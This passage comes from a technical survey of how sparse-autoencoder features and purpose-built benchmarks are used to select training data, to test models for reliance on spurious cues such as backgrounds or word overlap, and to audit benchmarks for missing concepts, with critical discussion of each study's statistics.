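An SAE method has the best result in five of the six columns, though not always the same one. Training on the whole collection gave 36.23% for Alpaca and 35.49% for WizardLM, higher than any subset. The gain was much larger on AlpacaEval 2.0, where a model trained on 5,000 WizardLM examples from greedy selection had a win rate of 19.61%, compared with 5.86% for one trained on the 5,000 longest responses.

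The number of active features in a text correlates with its length at 0.92, so a method that looks for new features will tend to choose long texts even if it doesn't select for length. Yang and colleagues use this correlation to explain why choosing the longest responses works well. The correlation also makes it hard to tell how much of their own method's gain comes from length. Their main comparisons don't include a random subset, so they can't show how much better any of these methods is than random selection.

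Two methods from 2026 do include this control, and both give some credit to features that the subset already covers. MASS, from Sun, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Hierarchical Data Selection via Manifold Coverage and Sparse Feature Coverage*, selects training examples for models that handle images and text. It first groups the examples by the general subject of their inputs. Within each group, it repeatedly adds the example with the highest sum of a quality score from a language model and this coverage gain:

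gain = (1 / |Ω|) · Σ<sub>j∈Ω</sub> (*k*<sub>j</sub> / *M*<sub>j</sub>) · 1 / (*n*<sub>j</sub> + 1)

Ω is the set of features active in the example, *k*<sub>j</sub> is the activation of feature *j*, *M*<sub>j</sub> is the highest activation of that feature in any example, and *n*<sub>j</sub> is the number of chosen examples that already have it. Dividing by |Ω| prevents an example from gaining an advantage just by having many features.

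*H-MSAE* (Cui, Cui and colleagues, 2026) organises features into a hierarchy, so an example with a specific feature also counts towards the broader features above it. A feature's value to the chosen subset is approximately *t*<sup>γ</sup>, where *t* is the feature's total activation across the subset, weighted by example quality, and γ is between 0 and 1. The quality scorer tends to give short conversations higher scores, so the method also limits how many examples it takes from each range of lengths.

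The following table shows how much one more example of a feature is worth under each rule, assuming full activation and equal quality, with γ set to ½ for illustration.

| Chosen examples that already have the feature | Yes/no coverage | MASS | H-MSAE |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.41 |
| 10 | 0 | 0.09 | 0.15 |
| 100 | 0 | 0.01 | 0.05 |

In the toy case, both newer rules would keep adding insults after the first. They still favour rare features over common ones and aren't designed to match how often a feature occurs in the task.

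Sun and colleagues report performance relative to training on the full dataset, which counts as 100. With 10% of Vision-Flan, an image-instruction collection, random selection scored 95.30, grouping by subject and then choosing at random scored 97.71, selecting by SAE features without the groups scored 101.44, and the complete method scored 102.12. Most of the gain therefore came from the step that uses SAE features. But if the version without groups kept the quality scores, those scores may account for part of its lead over random selection.

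Cui and colleagues chose 50,000 of the 939,000 conversations in Tulu 3, an instruction collection. Qwen3 models of three sizes had better average results when trained on this subset than on a random subset of the same size or the full collection. On the 8-billion-parameter model, their method scored 0.98 points higher than MIG, which relies on tags from a language model, and took about a fifth of the time. Random selection is a strong baseline, since elaborate methods did not always beat it on large collections in earlier work that Cui and colleagues cite.

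### An active feature need not affect the output

FAC Synthesis uses feature activation both to find gaps in the training data and to check the new examples. But an active feature may not affect the classifier's output, so a curator could fill 214 gaps in features that have no effect on it.

This objection is weaker here than for spurious cues. A curator removing a cue needs to know whether the current model relies on it, because otherwise there is nothing to fix. When she fills a gap, she adds examples with a feature the model has not yet learned from, so it matters more whether training on them improves the model. The experiment with 200 examples indicates that it does for the features as a group.

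The experiment doesn't show which features were responsible. With 20 active features per token, a 30-word query can activate several hundred. The query that fills the robbery gap is also a question, mentions a neighbour and uses informal language, and any of these could have helped the classifier.

Two further tests would show whether a particular feature affects the result. For a feature about robbery, researchers could subtract its contribution from the trained classifier's activations and check whether robbery queries get lower "toxic" scores. They could also train the classifier without the robbery examples and measure its accuracy on robbery queries alone. Li and colleagues vary the training data and report scores for a whole benchmark, which don't separate the effect of one feature from that of another.

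Other results suggest that coverage can help even if the features come from a different model than the one being trained. MASS applies its SAE to vectors from a separate embedding model, and H-MSAE applies its SAE to vectors from a frozen model used only to represent the conversations. Both methods still beat random selection. Qwen also learned more from queries based on Llama's features than from queries based on its own.

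The simplest explanation is that an SAE provides a detailed index of subjects and styles, and that examples from across the index make good training data. If so, coverage can be useful without revealing anything about what a model relies on, and the SAE should be compared with easier ways of making an index. For toxicity detection, researchers could ask a language model to list 214 kinds of toxic query and write an example of each, then train the same classifier on those examples.

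## Building tests for one particular reliance

A benchmark score such as a toxicity filter's AUPRC combines the effects of many features. To test whether a model relies on one particular cue, researchers build items in which that cue suggests the wrong answer. They can build these items in several ways, and a low score is stronger evidence of reliance with some methods than with others.

### Sentences that break a shortcut

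McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen (2019) introduced HANS in *Right for the Wrong Reasons*. HANS is the set of misleading sentence pairs on which UNMASK's retraining improved BERT's accuracy. They chose which misleading cues to test based on a hypothesis about the training data, without explaining any model. If every word of the second sentence in an MNLI pair also occurs in the first, the second usually follows from the first. A model could therefore learn to answer "follows" without considering word order.

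They tested this shortcut and two narrower versions of it. For each shortcut, the table gives an example it gets wrong and the numbers of MNLI training pairs it gets right and wrong. The counts in each row include those in the rows below.

| Answer "follows" if the second sentence | Example | Right | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| uses only words from the first | "The doctor was paid by the actor." "The doctor paid the actor." | 2,158 | 261 |
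| is an unbroken string of words from the first | "The doctor near the actor danced." "The actor danced." | 1,274 | 72 |
| is a complete grammatical unit of the first | "If the artist slept, the actor ran." "The artist slept." | 1,004 | 58 |

Even the 261 exceptions may not discourage a model from using the shortcut much, because 133 of them have a negation only in the first sentence. A model can get those right with another shortcut, treating negation as a sign of contradiction.

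McCoy and colleagues wrote ten templates for each shortcut, five where it gives the right answer and five where it doesn't, and generated 1,000 pairs from each. They used nouns that could plausibly swap places, so that a model could not answer by judging which sentence was more likely. They used only verbs that appear in the relevant constructions at least 50 times in MNLI.

A model that follows the shortcuts gets every pair right in one half of HANS and every pair wrong in the other. Its overall accuracy is 50%, which looks like guessing, so the two halves need separate scores. The four models in the original experiment, including BERT, had nearly perfect accuracy where the shortcuts work and mostly below 10% where they fail. BERT never recognised that "The judge called the lawyer" doesn't imply "The lawyer called the judge". Crowdworkers averaged 76%, but their errors were spread evenly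 across the two halves.

Accuracy far below 50% is more informative than accuracy near 50%, because a model answering at random would score about 50%. But Joshi and colleagues' results with RoBERTa suggest that HANS's unusual constructions may also cause errors. Testing the model on pairs with the same constructions but little word overlap would separate these errors from those caused by reliance on overlap.

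A high score can be misleading too. When McCoy and colleagues added 30,000 pairs built from the same templates to the training data, most of the models did very well on HANS. The researchers then left some templates out of the training data to see whether the improvement carried over to them. Sometimes it did, but BERT scored 0% on passive sentences where the answer is "follows". It seems to have replaced one shortcut with another, probably because the passives still in its training data all had the opposite answer.

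HANS is outdated as a test of current language models because it has been public since 2019 and a model can learn its thirty templates. It is still usable for small models with known training data.

### Photographs that show the cue without the object

A bird feeder is a harmful cue by the standard of *Spawrious* if a classifier labels an image of a feeder without a bird as "hummingbird". Neuhaus, Augustin and colleagues (2022) built a test for such cues, called Spurious ImageNet, in *Spurious Features Everywhere*.

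Like Singla and Feizi, they looked for cues inside a ResNet-50 trained to withstand malicious changes, or *adversarially trained*. For an image *x* and a class *k*, they multiplied each activation in the last layer before the output by its weight for the class:

ψ<sub>k</sub>(*x*) = *w*<sub>k</sub> ⊙ φ(*x*)

The entries of this vector add up to the class score, apart from a constant. Principal component analysis then finds the directions in which these vectors vary most across the class's training images. A direction often corresponds to a subgroup, such as hummingbirds at a feeder, and the class score splits into one contribution α<sub>l</sub>(*x*) per direction. (*Salient Imagenet*, which labels single neurons, missed the feeder.)

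For each of the 128 directions with the most variance, the researchers altered a plain grey image to increase α<sub>l</sub>. A person reviewed the ten directions whose altered images the network most confidently assigned to the class. The person marked a direction as spurious if three conditions held:

- the altered image mainly showed something other than the object
- the five training images with the highest α<sub>l</sub> all showed the same thing
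- the heatmaps lay mostly off the object

This took about 45 seconds per class. After a second person's check, there were 322 cues in 233 classes.

The test covers 100 of these cues, with 75 real photographs for each. The researchers ranked the nine million photographs in a public collection by α<sub>l</sub> and kept highly ranked ones in which two people saw the cue but not the object. The score for each class is an AUC (area under the curve), which for hummingbirds is the probability that a random test photograph of a hummingbird gets a higher "hummingbird" probability than a random photograph of a feeder alone. A model that ignores feeders should score close to 1. The adversarially trained ResNet-50 averaged 0.630 over the 100 classes, so the photograph of the cue alone got the higher probability in about 37% of comparisons.

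A low score is direct evidence of reliance because the photographs don't contain the object. Neuhaus and colleagues also removed the positive contributions of the spurious directions from the class scores. This raised the average AUC to 0.763 and lowered ordinary accuracy only from 57.4% to 56.8%. These results support their explanation of what the network was using.

Training data made a clear difference. A ConvNeXt-L network scored 0.803 after training only on ImageNet's 1,000 classes, and 0.910 when it was first trained on a larger version of ImageNet with about 21,000 classes. Some of the cues, including bird feeders, are classes of their own in the larger version.

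The absolute scores are less meaningful, because a photograph entered the test only if at least two of four ImageNet classifiers had mistaken it for the class. This biases the test against those four classifiers and others like them. *From What to How* (2025) used 50 of these cues, along with others, to test several versions of CLIP. The CLIP models were more robust to spurious cues than linear classifiers, and larger versions did better. Part of CLIP's advantage may come from how Neuhaus and colleagues selected the photographs.

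The published scores are for image classifiers that are several years old. The test also needs a probability for each ImageNet class, so it is hard to apply to models that answer in words.

### Photographs sorted by the strength of the cue

A curator can also make a test from photographs she already has. Moayeri, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Spuriosity Rankings*, extended *Salient Imagenet*'s labelling of neurons from 232 classes to all 1,000. Five neurons per class gave 5,000 pairs of class and neuron, of which annotators judged 630, from 357 classes, to be spurious. The spuriosity of image *x* for class *c* is

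(1 / |*S*(*c*)|) · Σ<sub>i∈S(c)</sub> (*r*<sub>i</sub>(*x*) − μ<sub>ic</sub>) / σ<sub>ic</sub>

where *S*(*c*) is the set of spurious neurons for the class, *r*<sub>i</sub>(*x*) is the activation of neuron *i*, and μ<sub>ic</sub> and σ<sub>ic</sub> are the mean and standard deviation of that activation within the class. For the class "otter", photographs with a lot of water get high values, and photographs of otters on land get low ones. The *spurious gap* is the model's accuracy on the ten validation images with the highest values minus its accuracy on the ten with the lowest.

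All 89 models in the comparison were less accurate on the photographs with the lowest values. CLIP models had the largest accuracy gaps and adversarially trained models the smallest. The classes with large gaps were mostly the same for every model. Moayeri and colleagues conclude that a model's bias depends far more on its training data than on its training method.

This would be encouraging for dataset builders, but the correlation between models has another possible cause. If the otters on land are also further away or partly hidden, every model will do worse on them, whatever its training data. The adversarially trained models also have small gaps, which suggests that the training method has some effect on the size of the bias.

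In some classes the gap was negative, meaning that models did worse when the cue was strong. Moayeri and colleagues found that the cue in these classes was often more closely associated with another class. Many of the photographs were also mislabelled or showed several objects, so a gap can partly reflect faulty labels.

The method can still reveal cues nobody has considered. The researchers fitted a new final layer for hair colour to the network and examined the neurons that mattered most. They found a link between skin colour and brown hair in the portrait dataset that others use to study the link between sex and blond hair.

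### How harder images produce the same gap

Suppose that a model recognises 90% of animals on their usual backgrounds and 70% on unusual ones. Reliance on the background could explain the fall. But suppose instead that the model ignores the background, recognises 95% of animals in clear photographs, and recognises 45% in photographs where the animal is small or half hidden. If 10% of the photographs with usual backgrounds are unclear, and 50% of those with unusual backgrounds are, then:

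- accuracy on usual backgrounds = 0.9 × 95% + 0.1 × 45% = 90%
- accuracy on unusual backgrounds = 0.5 × 95% + 0.5 × 45% = 70%

The gap is 20 points, and none of it comes from the background.

Matched pairs of photographs can distinguish between the explanations. A tester could take 100 of the photographs with unusual backgrounds and make a second version of each, with the same animal at the same size and in the same pose against a usual background. The table shows results that would fit each explanation.

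| | The model relies on the background | The photographs are harder |
|---|---|---|
| Right on both backgrounds | 68 | 67 |
| Right only on the usual background | 22 | 3 |
| Right only on the unusual background | 2 | 3 |
| Wrong on both | 8 | 27 |
| Accuracy, usual background | 90% | 70% |
| Accuracy, unusual background | 70% | 70% |

Only the pairs in which the answer changes contribute to the difference. The difference is (22 − 2) / 100 = 20 points in the first column of numbers and zero in the other.

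In practice, both explanations may be partly right. Let *U* be the accuracy on the original photographs with usual backgrounds, *C* the accuracy on those with unusual backgrounds, and *M* the accuracy on the animals moved from unusual to usual backgrounds. Then

*U* − *C* = (*U* − *M*) + (*M* − *C*)

If *M* is 78%, harder photographs account for 12 of the 20 points and the background for 8. Both versions of each pair should go through the same editing program, as with Reber and colleagues' double rewrites. Otherwise, side effects of the editing could lower *M* and make the background seem less important than it is.

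### CounterAnimal and its critics

In *A Sober Look at the Robustness of CLIPs to Spurious Features*, Wang, Lin and Chen (2024) built the CounterAnimal benchmark to test CLIP. It has ordinary photographs of 45 kinds of animal, some taken against common backgrounds and some against unusual ones. They treated CLIP's fall in accuracy on unusual backgrounds as a measure of its reliance on the background. But the two groups contain different photographs, so the fall could come from the backgrounds or from other differences between the photographs.

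Agarwal, Karanam and Gandhi (2025), in *Concept Regions Matter*, examined the errors of one CLIP model, which misclassified 32.1% of the photographs with common backgrounds and 46.6% of those with unusual ones. They used a heatmap method that groups similar patches of an image, blocks the model's attention to one group at a time, and measures how much worse the image then matches the name of the predicted class. They counted an error as background-driven if the heatmap for the wrong answer lay mainly on the background.

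These made up 6.23% of the errors on common backgrounds and 7.26% on unusual ones, or about 2.0% and 3.4% of all the photographs in each group. They therefore account for only about 1.4 points of the 14.5-point gap. Confusion between similar animals, such as jaguars and cheetahs, was much more common.

This method probably underestimates the effect of the background, because it explains why the model gave the wrong answer rather than why it failed to give the right one. Suppose a model recognises a ptarmigan, a grouse that turns white in winter, partly by the snow around it. If the ground is bare, the model may answer "prairie chicken", and the heatmap for that answer may lie entirely on the bird. Agarwal and colleagues would count this as confusion between similar animals, even though the model would have been right in snow.

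Hiding the background is a better test. *Are We Done with Object-Centric Learning?* (2025) did this with OCCAM, a method that masks out everything except the object. For two of the CLIP models, the gaps of around 10% and 6% hardly changed, so reliance on the background can't be their only cause, though poor masks could also affect the results.

Other evidence confirms that CLIP uses backgrounds. *Perceptual Grouping in Contrastive Vision-Language Models* (2022) tested OpenAI's CLIP on Waterbirds, where the same cut-out birds appear on different backgrounds. The model recognised 88.3% of waterbirds on water but 70.1% on land, and 99.1% of landbirds on land but 90.5% on water. So Wang and colleagues were probably right that CLIP relies on backgrounds, but CounterAnimal can't measure how much.

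Agarwal and colleagues made a replacement called COVAR. They took 50 photographs from each of 33 ImageNet classes and used an image editor to place every object in 20 backgrounds. The CLIP model they had examined was on average 23.78 points less accurate on the edited images than on the originals. Accuracy hardly changed for some classes but fell by more than 50 points for others. Some of the drop may come from the editing itself, since the originals were unedited.

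They also changed the objects' size, angle and position. A larger CLIP model's accuracy was 62.2% on the images with new backgrounds and 32.6% when the objects were also rescaled. So a difference in the animals' size alone could produce a gap as large as CounterAnimal's. The best of 18 CLIP and closely related models averaged 56.8% over all the variations.

CounterAnimal has the same selection problem as Spurious ImageNet. According to Agarwal and colleagues, its groups depend on CLIP's accuracy, so the photographs with unusual backgrounds are ones that CLIP classifies less accurately. Wang and colleagues report that the cues in CounterAnimal have little influence on ImageNet classifiers. Neither dataset allows a fair comparison between the two kinds of model, because CLIP looks less robust than ImageNet classifiers on a test selected with CLIP and more robust on cues selected with ImageNet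 classifiers.

Researchers still use CounterAnimal. *SwordBench* (2026) says the fall in accuracy shows that CLIP partly relies on the background. *Birds of a Feather Flock Together* (2026) makes better use of the photographs by training models to distinguish two similar animals, each photographed against only one background, and then testing them with the backgrounds swapped. If the swapped photographs were only harder, accuracy would fall towards 50%, but a model that relied on the background would score well below that. However, the result shows what a model learns from a skewed training set, not what it relied on before that training.

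### Noise in the foreground or the background

Another way to hold the object constant is to damage one part of an image at a time. Moayeri, Pope and colleagues (2022), in *A Comprehensive Study of Image Classification Model Sensitivity*, tested the general hypothesis that models use the background, without choosing a specific cue. They collected about 26,000 ImageNet photographs in ten broad classes, with outlines of the objects, and called the collection RIVAL10. From each test photograph *x*, they made two noisy versions:

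- noisy foreground = clip(*x* + *n* ⊙ *m*)
- noisy background = clip(*x* + *n* ⊙ (1 − *m*))

Here *n* is random noise, *m* is 1 on the object and 0 elsewhere, and "clip" keeps pixel values in the valid range. They then computed relative foreground sensitivity (RFS) from the accuracy with a noisy foreground, *a*<sub>fg</sub>, the accuracy with a noisy background, *a*<sub>bg</sub>, and the mean of the two, *ā*:

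RFS = (*a*<sub>bg</sub> − *a*<sub>fg</sub>) / (2 · min(*ā*, 1 − *ā*))

The denominator is the largest gap possible for a model with that mean accuracy. If a model scores 80% with noisy backgrounds and 60% with noisy foregrounds, its RFS is 0.2 / 0.6 = 0.33. A more robust model with scores of 95% and 85% has a smaller gap but a higher RFS, 0.1 / 0.2 = 0.5. A negative RFS means noise in the background lowers accuracy more than noise on the object does.

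Models were more sensitive to the foreground on average. Adversarially trained ResNets had the lowest RFS, and CLIP and other contrastively trained models, which learn by matching related inputs, also scored low. The result for adversarial training seems to conflict with the spuriosity rankings, where adversarially trained models had the smallest gaps. Evidently a model can do well on one test of reliance and poorly on another, so no single score should be used as a general measure.

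Both noisy versions come from the same photograph, so a low RFS can't result from one set of photographs being harder. But a model may react to the noise itself, as it may to a grey square. Equal noise per pixel also disturbs a large background more in total than a small object, but the researchers got similar results when they held the total disturbance equal.

Researchers can make the test more specific if they already know where the cue is. *Core Risk Minimization using Salient ImageNet* (2022) added noise only to regions that *Salient Imagenet* had marked as spurious. On photographs of loggerhead turtles with one background cue, a ResNet-50's accuracy fell by 73.8 points from 96.9%, and a CLIP model's fell by 53.8 points from 84.6%. These results and those on RIVAL10 are for models from 2022 or earlier, so they are an outdated guide to current ones, but the procedure works with any image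 model.

### Cues mined from a model's errors

Models that answer questions about images don't have a fixed list of classes, and their training data are usually too large to search for correlations. Yang, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Escaping the SpuriVerse*, therefore began with mistakes. They built a benchmark called SpuriVerse in five steps:

1. GPT-4o answered 55,911 multiple-choice questions from existing benchmarks and got 11,225 wrong.
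2. GPT-4o reviewed these errors and proposed cues that might have caused them. This left 1,717 questions.
3. Two of the researchers reviewed the proposals and kept 194 questions.
4. For each question, GPT-4o described two scenes with the same correct answer, one with the cue and one without. An image generator made ten images of each scene.
5. Three models answered the question for every image. The researchers kept a cue if it lowered at least one model's accuracy by 30 points or more. This left 124 cues.

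For example, an umbrella may lead a model to say the weather is rainy even though sunlight is visible. The final test has 1,364 questions, with one original photograph and ten generated images for each cue.

The last step is the most important, because it tests the proposed cause. But with ten images per scene, a 30-point difference is only three images. If a cue has no effect and a model gets half the images right with or without it, the chance of a difference that large in the expected direction is about 13%. With three such models answering independently, the chance that at least one passes is about 35%. Some of the 124 cues may therefore be false. The researchers also define spurious correlation broadly, to include mistaking a mannequin for a person because the two look alike.

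They tested 15 models. The table shows seven of them.

| Model | Original photographs | Generated images with the cue | Random questions from the same benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-11B | 37.90% | 42.58% | 73.06% |
| Qwen-VL-Max | 37.10% | 42.90% | 78.79% |
| o4-mini | 33.06% | 51.45% | 82.02% |
| o3 | 29.03% | 50.00% | 85.48% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 27.42% | 37.42% | 78.79% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 20.16% | 34.60% | 80.56% |
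| GPT-4o | 15.32% | 47.02% | 82.74% |
| Guessing | 40.70% | 40.70% | 40.70% |

Every model did worse than guessing on the original photographs, so the models share many of GPT-4o's mistakes. GPT-4o itself scored low largely because the researchers chose questions it had got wrong. The generated images give a fairer comparison between models.

Yang and colleagues attribute the difference from the random questions to the cues. But questions that GPT-4o got wrong are probably harder in other ways. The images generated without the cue would be a better comparison, because the question and correct answer stay the same. This would remove most of the difference in difficulty, though the images aren't exact matched pairs because the generator drew each one separately.

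When the researchers prompted GPT-4o to describe possible spurious features and then answer without using them, its accuracy on the original photographs rose from 16.13% to 41.94%. Prompting it only to think step by step raised accuracy to 25.00%.

To test whether training could help with cues a model had not seen, they split the cues into separate training, validation and test sets, then fine-tuned two small open models. The results are averages over five different splits of the cues.

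| Fine-tuning data | Llama, unseen cues | Qwen, unseen cues | Llama, random questions | Qwen, random questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 41.60% | 35.20% | 73.44% | 81.20% |
| Random questions | 48.80% | 34.40% | 71.20% | 79.84% |
| Original photographs with cues | 59.20% | 45.60% | 66.48% | 81.36% |
| Generated images with cues | 80.00% | 78.40% | 56.80% | 67.20% |
| Generated images and random questions | 71.20% | 64.80% | 64.72% | 74.48% |

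The improvement on unseen cues is large, but each test set had only about 25 original photographs. Yang and colleagues conclude that the models learned to ignore shortcuts in general and attend to the whole scene. They take the lower accuracy on random questions as a sign that the models had needed shortcuts to do well.

A simpler explanation could account for both results. In nearly all the fine-tuning examples with cues, the cue suggests a wrong answer. A model could learn to avoid the most obvious answer without examining the scene any more carefully, and it would then do worse on ordinary questions, where the obvious answer is usually right. The preference pairs where jargon appeared only in rejected answers had the same flaw. Adding examples in which the cue suggests the right answer would remove the incentive to avoid the obvious answer, and testing on such examples would show whether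 the models had learned to ignore the cue or to distrust it.

SpuriVerse is the most up to date of these tests, but its scores are from mid-2025 and developers have since released newer models. Its questions will also become less useful as models stop making GPT-4o's mistakes. Researchers could repeat the procedure with a newer model's errors.

*SpurLens* (2025) also looks for cues in models that handle images and text, and automates the search. For the ImageNet class "baby pacifier", the cue was "teething toy" in all five sets of results, with gaps between 40.0 and 75.3. For "hard disk drive", the cues varied and the gaps ranged from −2.7 to 4.7, so there is little sign of reliance on any of them.

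An earlier search found a different cue for pacifiers. *Mitigating Spurious Correlations in Multi-modal Models during Fine-tuning* (2023) reports that CLIP's accuracy on pacifiers falls by 69.1% when there is no baby in the picture. A model could rely on both babies and teething toys, but the photographs with and without a baby may also differ in other ways. Removing only the baby or only the toy from a photograph would show how much the model relies on each.

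## Auditing a benchmark for missing concepts

Each test in the previous section starts from particular cues, but most benchmarks are broader collections of questions with a single overall score, which depends on their mix of subjects. *Uncovering Competency Gaps in Large Language Models and Their Benchmarks* (Bohacek, Scherrer and colleagues, 2025) cites an experiment in which the overall score on MATH, a collection of maths problems, was 54%, while scores on individual topics ranged from 27% to 74%.

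The Competency Gaps method takes its list of topics from a sparse autoencoder (SAE), whose features it calls concepts. It looks for "benchmark gaps", concepts that a benchmark hardly contains, and "model gaps", concepts on which the model does badly. FAC Synthesis used SAE features in a similar way to find gaps in training data, but it recorded only whether each feature was present, whereas Competency Gaps measures how much of each concept there is.

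### From activations to scores

The method runs every question through the model and records how active each concept is on each token. The activation score of concept *c* on question *i* is the average over the question's |*x*<sub>i</sub>| tokens:

*s*<sub>c,i</sub> = (1 / |*x*<sub>i</sub>|) · Σ<sub>j</sub> SAE(*x*<sub>i,j</sub>, *c*)

Dividing by length keeps long questions from dominating. Two further scores describe each concept in a benchmark:

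- coverage = the concept's total activation, Σ<sub>i</sub> *s*<sub>c,i</sub>, divided by the average total across all concepts
- performance = Σ<sub>i</sub> *m*(*i*) · *s*<sub>c,i</sub> / Σ<sub>i</sub> *s*<sub>c,i</sub>

Here *m*(*i*) is the model's score on question *i*, such as 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, so performance is accuracy weighted by activation.

For example, a benchmark might have three word problems, and a dictionary might have three concepts. The model solves the first and third problems but fails the second, a politely worded question about when a roast will be done.

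| | Addition | Cooking times | Polite wording |
|---|---|---|---|
| Problem 1 (right) | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| Problem 2 (wrong) | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| Problem 3 (right) | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Total activation | 6 | 2 | 1 |
| Coverage | 2 | 0.67 | 0.33 |
| Performance | 0.83 | 0 | 0 |

The average total is 3, so the coverage scores are 6/3, 2/3 and 1/3. Because the scores always average 1, a concept's coverage depends on the totals for the other concepts. Adding problems that raised the total for addition from 6 to 15 would lower the coverage of cooking times from 0.67 to 0.33, even though the benchmark would still contain the question about the roast.

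A more serious problem with the performance scores is that a concept can score low because of another concept that occurs with it. Cooking times and polite wording both score zero because they occur only in the problem that the model failed. The model may be bad at adding minutes to hours, but it's unlikely that politeness confused it. To check each concept, a tester could remove the polite wording in one version of the problem and replace the cooking time with a plain number in another.

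Bohacek and colleagues combine several benchmarks by averaging each score across them, with equal weight per benchmark. They call a concept "missing" if its average coverage is below a small cutoff, printed as e<sup>−5</sup>, or about 0.007. Of the remaining concepts, the lowest tenth are "underrepresented" and the highest tenth "overrepresented", so even a well-balanced set of benchmarks will have underrepresented concepts.

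### What ten benchmarks leave out

Bohacek and colleagues audited ten benchmarks with Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct: two on factual accuracy, two on maths, four on reasoning and two on social bias. Most concepts had low coverage and a few had very high coverage. The ten most covered included a marker for the start of a new conversation and discussions of English football, especially the Manchester teams. The ten least covered included the idea that the assistant should keep professional boundaries when a user asks it to play a role.

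The same 314 concepts, about 1% of the dictionary, were missing from all ten benchmarks. Many concern the assistant's own conduct, such as explaining why it needs more information or describing its limitations. Others are legal, such as regulatory compliance.

Some of these gaps may arise because the formula uses only the text of the questions for the ten benchmarks. A feature for "the assistant is explaining its limitations" would probably be most active during the assistant's answer, so it could be absent from the questions even if they often prompt such answers. But leaving out the answers may not fully explain the gaps. For Chatbot Arena, where people compare two models' answers, the researchers included the answers in the analysis, and one of the least covered concepts was still that the assistant should reject inappropriate requests.

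The researchers also looked for gaps within each benchmark's own subject. They gave a language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, the list of missing concepts and asked which ones the benchmark should contain. AGIEval, which tests reasoning, lacked "the need for thorough and objective assessment of evidence". SocialIQA, which tests social common sense, lacked "instructions about how someone should behave or what qualities to embody". This second gap may be less serious than its label suggests, because the feature may respond mainly to instructions that tell a chatbot which character to play. Other labels can mislead too. For example, a feature in Llama-3.1-8B, which reads only text, was labelled as image contrast adjustment but turned out to respond to Photoshop scripts and image metadata.

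A check on MMLU, a broad test of school and university subjects, is more convincing because it doesn't depend on the labels. Using features from another small model, Qwen3-4B, the researchers looked for pairs of concepts that rarely occurred together, such as "Cuba" with "invasions or military conflict", and "historical events and organizations" with "Saudi Arabia/Middle East". These two pairs suggested that MMLU might have no questions about the Cuban Missile Crisis or the Arab Spring, and the researchers report that a keyword search and a manual review found none. The two examples show that the method can find real omissions, but someone would have to check a random sample of its suggestions to estimate how often they are right.

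Bohacek and colleagues recommend writing new questions from such a list, adding them to the benchmark and repeating the audit. They don't do this themselves, so their paper has no evidence that a benchmark rebuilt this way would be better. Researchers could test this by adding 200 questions on missing, relevant concepts to one copy of a benchmark and 200 ordinary new questions to another. The audit would have been useful if scores on the first copy predicted more accurately how models perform in real use.

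### Model gaps and known weaknesses

Llama performed worst on concepts including politely rejecting inappropriate requests, cooking times in recipes, historical dates, palindromes and the addition sign. The researchers take this as support for the method, because earlier work had already found language models weak in these areas. They also report a weakness they consider new, on questions related to intuitive understanding, and give two examples that the model got wrong.

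The result on refusals is hard to interpret because none of the ten benchmarks tests refusals. A low score for "politely reject" means the model often answered wrongly when this feature was active, perhaps on a maths problem or a question about stereotypes, so it doesn't show that the model refuses badly.

Rare concepts are also more likely to meet the definition of a model gap. A concept counts as a gap if its performance score is below the same cutoff of about 0.007, so the model must fail nearly every question in which the concept is active. This would almost never happen to a concept active in hundreds of questions, because its score would be close to the model's ordinary accuracy. But if a concept is active in only one question, a single wrong answer is enough. More than 8,000 of Llama's concepts qualified, and many of them may be based on only a few questions each. For the models they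 added later, the researchers sensibly restricted their examples to concepts with at least 50 questions in at least five benchmarks.

Their stability tests don't remove this worry. When they repeated the analysis 100 times, leaving out a random fifth of the questions each time, the performance scores had a standard deviation of only 0.014. But if a concept occurs in only one question and the model fails it, the concept scores zero in every repetition that includes that question, so its score looks perfectly stable. New questions with the same concept would be a better test.

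The appendices compare Competency Gaps with two other ways of finding weaknesses. AutoDetect has language models write questions in 116 categories and adapt them to the tested model's weaknesses. The other, garak, sends a model prompts designed to expose security and safety problems, and the comparison uses 11 of its categories. A language model matched each category with SAE concepts. The last column of the table gives the total number of gaps Competency Gaps reported, including those the other method also reported.

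| | Categories | Flagged by the other method | Of those, also flagged by Competency Gaps | All flagged by Competency Gaps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AutoDetect, Llama | 116 | 43 | 42 | 115 |
| AutoDetect, Gemma | 116 | 43 | 43 | 116 |
| garak, Llama | 11 | 3 | 3 | 9 |
| garak, Gemma | 11 | 9 | 9 | 11 |

Bohacek and colleagues' method recovered 98% to 100% of the gaps that the others had found. They emphasise this result, but it proves little. As the last column shows, the method flagged every category in both comparisons on Gemma-2-2B, so labelling every category a gap would have done equally well. We would expect this if one bad concept is enough to flag a category. If 8,000 of about 45,000 concepts are gaps, a category matched with 20 random concepts has a 98% chance of containing at least one gap.

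A comparison with Arena-Hard-Auto raises doubts about the coverage scores too. Arena-Hard-Auto uses a language model to judge whether each question requires each of seven qualities, such as creativity or technical accuracy. On four of the eleven benchmarks compared, including the maths collection GSM8K, fewer questions required creativity than any other quality, yet the concepts matched with creativity had the highest average coverage. A concept related to creativity can evidently be active on a question that doesn't test creativity.

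EvalTree, a fourth method, sorts a benchmark's questions into a tree of skills and flags branches where accuracy is significantly low. On MATH, it found that a small DeepSeek model was weak at problems about the roots of polynomials. The worst concepts that Competency Gaps found for this model across the benchmarks included "boxed numerical answers" and "multi-digit numbers". A curator would know from EvalTree's description what questions to write, but "boxed numerical answers" describes a format that may be common in hard problems.

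The researchers did test one model gap by changing the input. Qwen3-4B had a low score for "foreign languages, names", so they wrote a logic problem about two people and ran it ten times with names and ten times without. The model answered correctly eight times when the people had no names, and three times when they were called Omar and Mahmoud. This is the right kind of test, but it is very small. A difference at least this large, in either direction, would occur by chance about 7% of the time, and all the runs used the same problem. The test also needed a third version, with names like Tom and Henry, to distinguish an effect of foreign names from an effect of names in general.

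### Missing from the dictionary or irrelevant to the test

An audit can only find a concept missing if the SAE has a feature for it. A small model may have no feature for a specialised subject, so the audit wouldn't list that subject, even though it could be one of the model's worst.

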